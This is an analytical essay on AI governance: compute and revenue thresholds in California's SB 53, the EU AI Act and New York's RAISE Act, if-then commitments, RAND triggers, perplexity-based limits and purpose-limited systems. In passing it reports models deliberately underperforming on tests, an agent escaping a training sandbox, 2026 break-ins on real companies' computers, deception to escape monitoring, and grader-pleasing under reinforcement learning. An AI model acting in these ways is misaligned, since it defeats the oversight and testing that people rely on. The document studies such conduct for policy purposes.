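Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. On the face of it, these are not "frontier models" under California's law. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

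In March 2025, Willison (2025) recorded Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger, and some probably are. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that the disclosure is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10^26. If one of them does, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish a safety report only for models above that threshold. A company with no model above the threshold would have no such duty, even if its models were as capable as the Claude models below it.

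Better methods make a fixed threshold weaker every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given capability takes C₀ operations today, then in t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

After two years, reaching the same capability takes one thirty-sixth as much computation, so a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2.8 × 10^24. A developer who stayed just below a threshold of 10^26 operations could by then build a model that would take about 3.6 × 10^27 with today's methods. If the same rate has applied since December 2023, matching a model that was at the EU threshold then takes about 5 × 10^22 operations now.

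The sixfold figure is an average with wide uncertainty, and the gain may be smaller for the hardest capabilities. Some of the gain also depends on large models, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. The EU Act's preamble counts computation used to generate training data, but California's definition does not mention it, so a developer could argue that the larger model's computation doesn't count.

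Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have to halve it about every four and a half months, and they would soon be regulating people they never meant to regulate. If a model costs $60 million to train today, better methods alone would cut the cost of an equivalent one to about $1.7 million in two years, which many universities could afford. A fixed threshold exempts small developers but also exempts more and more capable models, while a falling one covers both. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or every model above a certain level of danger, and legislators have not clearly decided. SB 53's stated aims include both tracking the frontier and sparing smaller companies behind it, and the California Legislature conceded that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

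The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on other evidence such as test results or the number of business users. In California, only the legislature can change the definition, but the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Kaplan's disclosure is a good reason for the department to recommend a change.

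The same arithmetic affects treaties that would have inspectors watch large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for such plans, since a group with unmonitored chips might soon have enough of them. If a hidden group has one hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and better methods cut that requirement sixfold each year, the group would have enough in about two and a half years. Nesov replied that the most dangerous capabilities may need 10^26 operations or more even with the newest methods. Monitoring chips could therefore still delay a hidden project, but probably not for decades.

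### Limiting research instead of models

A rule can also limit the total computation a company spends on making AI more capable, whatever the size of any one model. This assumes that progress depends on experiments, and that experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

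Halving research compute would then slow progress by about 27 percent, and a company would need 1.8 times as much labour to make up for it. AI agents could supply that labour fairly quickly, so the limit would have to keep tightening. Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. He puts AI's share below half once he accounts for growth in research compute, and this makes him more favourable to limits on research compute.

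The obvious way to get round such a limit is to call capability research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that still works when companies relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Their definition includes an exemption for safety research, but they would drop it if it proves too hard to judge. An inspector would need to see what a company's chips were doing, which is much more intrusive than asking for one number per model.

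### Duties that do not depend on compute

Almost every safety duty in SB 53 applies only to developers of models above the 10^26 threshold. Developers of smaller models are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents, and the whistleblower protections cover only staff of frontier developers. Ordinary law on fraud, negligence and computer crime applies to everyone, but it doesn't address testing a model before release.

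More of the EU Act would still work if its compute threshold failed. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. These duties also depend partly on compute, because the Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act's rules on use have no compute test. They ban practices such as social scoring and impose duties on "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire, although the Commission proposed postponing those duties in November 2025.

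Rules on use require the least guessing about future designs, since an unfair hiring decision is unfair whatever kind of program made it. They are therefore the natural choice for anyone who accepts the guardrail claim. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, before any customer had used the models for a regulated purpose.

Company size is easy to check, and lawmakers increasingly rely on it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's bill originally covered models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs to train. The final version, like California's law, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation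 from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger if the next important idea comes from a new company. LeCun's AMI Labs would stay out of the top group until its annual sales passed $500 million, however capable its models were. If his design also needed far less computation to train than an LLM, as he hopes, the compute test might not cover it either. Sceptics who expect general-purpose AI to come from a new method therefore have the strongest reason to doubt both tests.

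Incident-reporting rules don't depend on forecasts of design or cost, but legislators still have to guess what a serious incident will look like. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the RAISE Act gives 72 hours. SB 53's definition covers model theft and loss of control if they cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere caused no known injuries or damage on that scale, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably had no duty under this definition to report them, even though they are the most informative AI accidents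 so far. Requiring developers to report near misses, as aviation authorities have long encouraged pilots to do, would fix this with little added burden.

### If-then commitments

Companies have tied most of their own promises to measured capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use their safety frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without better safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Developers test each new model for these capabilities and promise that, if it has one, they will hold back its release, or even further training, until the safeguards are ready.

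A commitment to add a safeguard once tests show that a system has a certain capability suits people who disagree about timelines. A sceptic who thinks the capability is forty years away can accept the commitment because they expect it to require only testing until then. Someone who expects the capability next year gets the safeguard when it is needed.

It does require a test that works. One method is to give novices a simulated version of the dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. Suppose the model's help raises the true success rate from 10 to 30 percent. A trial with 20 people in each group would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so a developer could easily conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Models that recognise a test may also deliberately underperform. More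 generally, Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

The timing of tests also matters. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year. If the length of tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between reviews. By default, developers must also report risks from models in internal use every three months, over which task length would grow about 1.8-fold.

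If only the company can enforce a trigger, it can also withdraw the trigger when it becomes hard to honour. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but the company could have made it in 2023.

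Companies sometimes pause voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run by six weeks in November. Each company chose how long to pause, and no outsider could have forced it to pause for longer.

State law now makes such promises somewhat firmer. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But it sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so a developer may still weaken a trigger as long as it does so publicly.

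### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose two triggers for governments planning on a long timeline. Officials should revise their assumptions if AI systems show they can complete multi-week software projects autonomously, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Reaching a trigger would start a reassessment rather than a ban, so a false alarm would do little harm.

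The date of the software trigger depends on how an official reads "can complete." If it means succeeding half the time, AI's time horizon was about one work week in September 2026. Two weeks is one doubling away, which would come around the turn of the year on the recent trend, or in April 2027 on the slower trend since 2019. If it means succeeding 80 percent of the time, the horizon was only about 13 hours, assuming failures are equally likely at every point in a task. Two weeks would then be 2.6 doublings away, or about June 2027 on the recent trend. Axiom's 24-day mathematical project would hardly count, because people directed the agents. These dates are months apart, but all fall well before a typical government agency could write a new plan.

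The research trigger may be just as close. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1 percent of its research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass half in February 2027. New methods often spread along an S-shaped curve, and if the share followed one through the same two points, it would pass half by the end of October 2026. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right. "Led" may also be a weaker standard than "substantially automated", and the estimates cover only one company.

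Officials can observe this trigger only with the companies' help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power, and that independent evaluators work inside each company to check the figures. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share this information individually because competitors and regulators could use it. A government that wants to use this trigger would probably have to require companies to report the figures first.

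### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p₁, p₂ and so on. Its average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

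and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

One clear advantage of basing limits on perplexity rather than compute is that they still apply if a better method reaches the same perplexity with a sixth of the operations, which could bring a system under a compute limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone.

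Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, a problem Anthropic also cited in February.

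Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to this one. The most serious is that perplexity does not measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
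| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic tested the models under different conditions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a gap of 22 points at the same loss is too large to dismiss. Loss and capabilities have also diverged in the other direction. Radar Digital reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as before, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

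Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, he objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. This fits the experiments on o3, in which more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted.

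These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still serve as a warning. Kaplan accepts that a low loss indicates at least a certain level of capability, so it would be a good reason to test a model more carefully, though a high loss would not be a reason to test it less.

He would instead track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, with independent auditors inside the companies. These measures cover far more of what matters, but they bring back all the difficulties of testing, and a company could dispute three numbers more easily than one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a simpler companion rule that companies wait a set number of days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to measure danger precisely,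 though somebody still has to decide which models count as leading.

### Limiting a system to a stated purpose

All these rules try to identify dangerous general-purpose systems. Regulators could instead require each system to have a stated purpose and test it for that purpose, as they do with medical devices. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, without building one agent that does everything.

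A narrow purpose makes testing possible because the tester knows roughly what the system will face. If a system has a probability q of failing seriously on each case, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

n ≈ 3/q.

To be 95 percent confident that a program for reading X-rays fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a regulator needs about 30,000 test cases without a failure, which is feasible for X-rays. This test works for any design, including one that nobody has thought of yet, so it is one of the few guardrails that someone who fully accepts the character claim could endorse. But the result holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

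Nobody can list every case a general-purpose model will face. If a model did 1,000 jobs, the same standard would require 30 million tests, and testing every pair of jobs would require about 15 billion. Users would still think of jobs that were not on the list. California's law defines the models it covers partly by their "generality of output". It requires developers to publish each model's intended uses but does not limit the model to them.

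Many companies now build narrow products on general models, and these products are harder to test than they look. An airline's customer chatbot may still be able to write malicious code if someone asks in the right way, because the underlying model retains that ability. A purpose written in the chatbot's instructions is a weak limit, since the models in the 2026 break-ins also had a stated purpose and pursued it on real companies' computers.

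Permissions are a stronger limit, because they restrict what a system can do regardless of what it tries to do. An airline can limit its chatbot's access to bookings and refunds under $200, and a tester can then check the worst the chatbot could do with that access. This works well for narrow jobs, but an agent that runs a whole department needs access to email, payments and the internet, and its owner can't test every way it might combine them.
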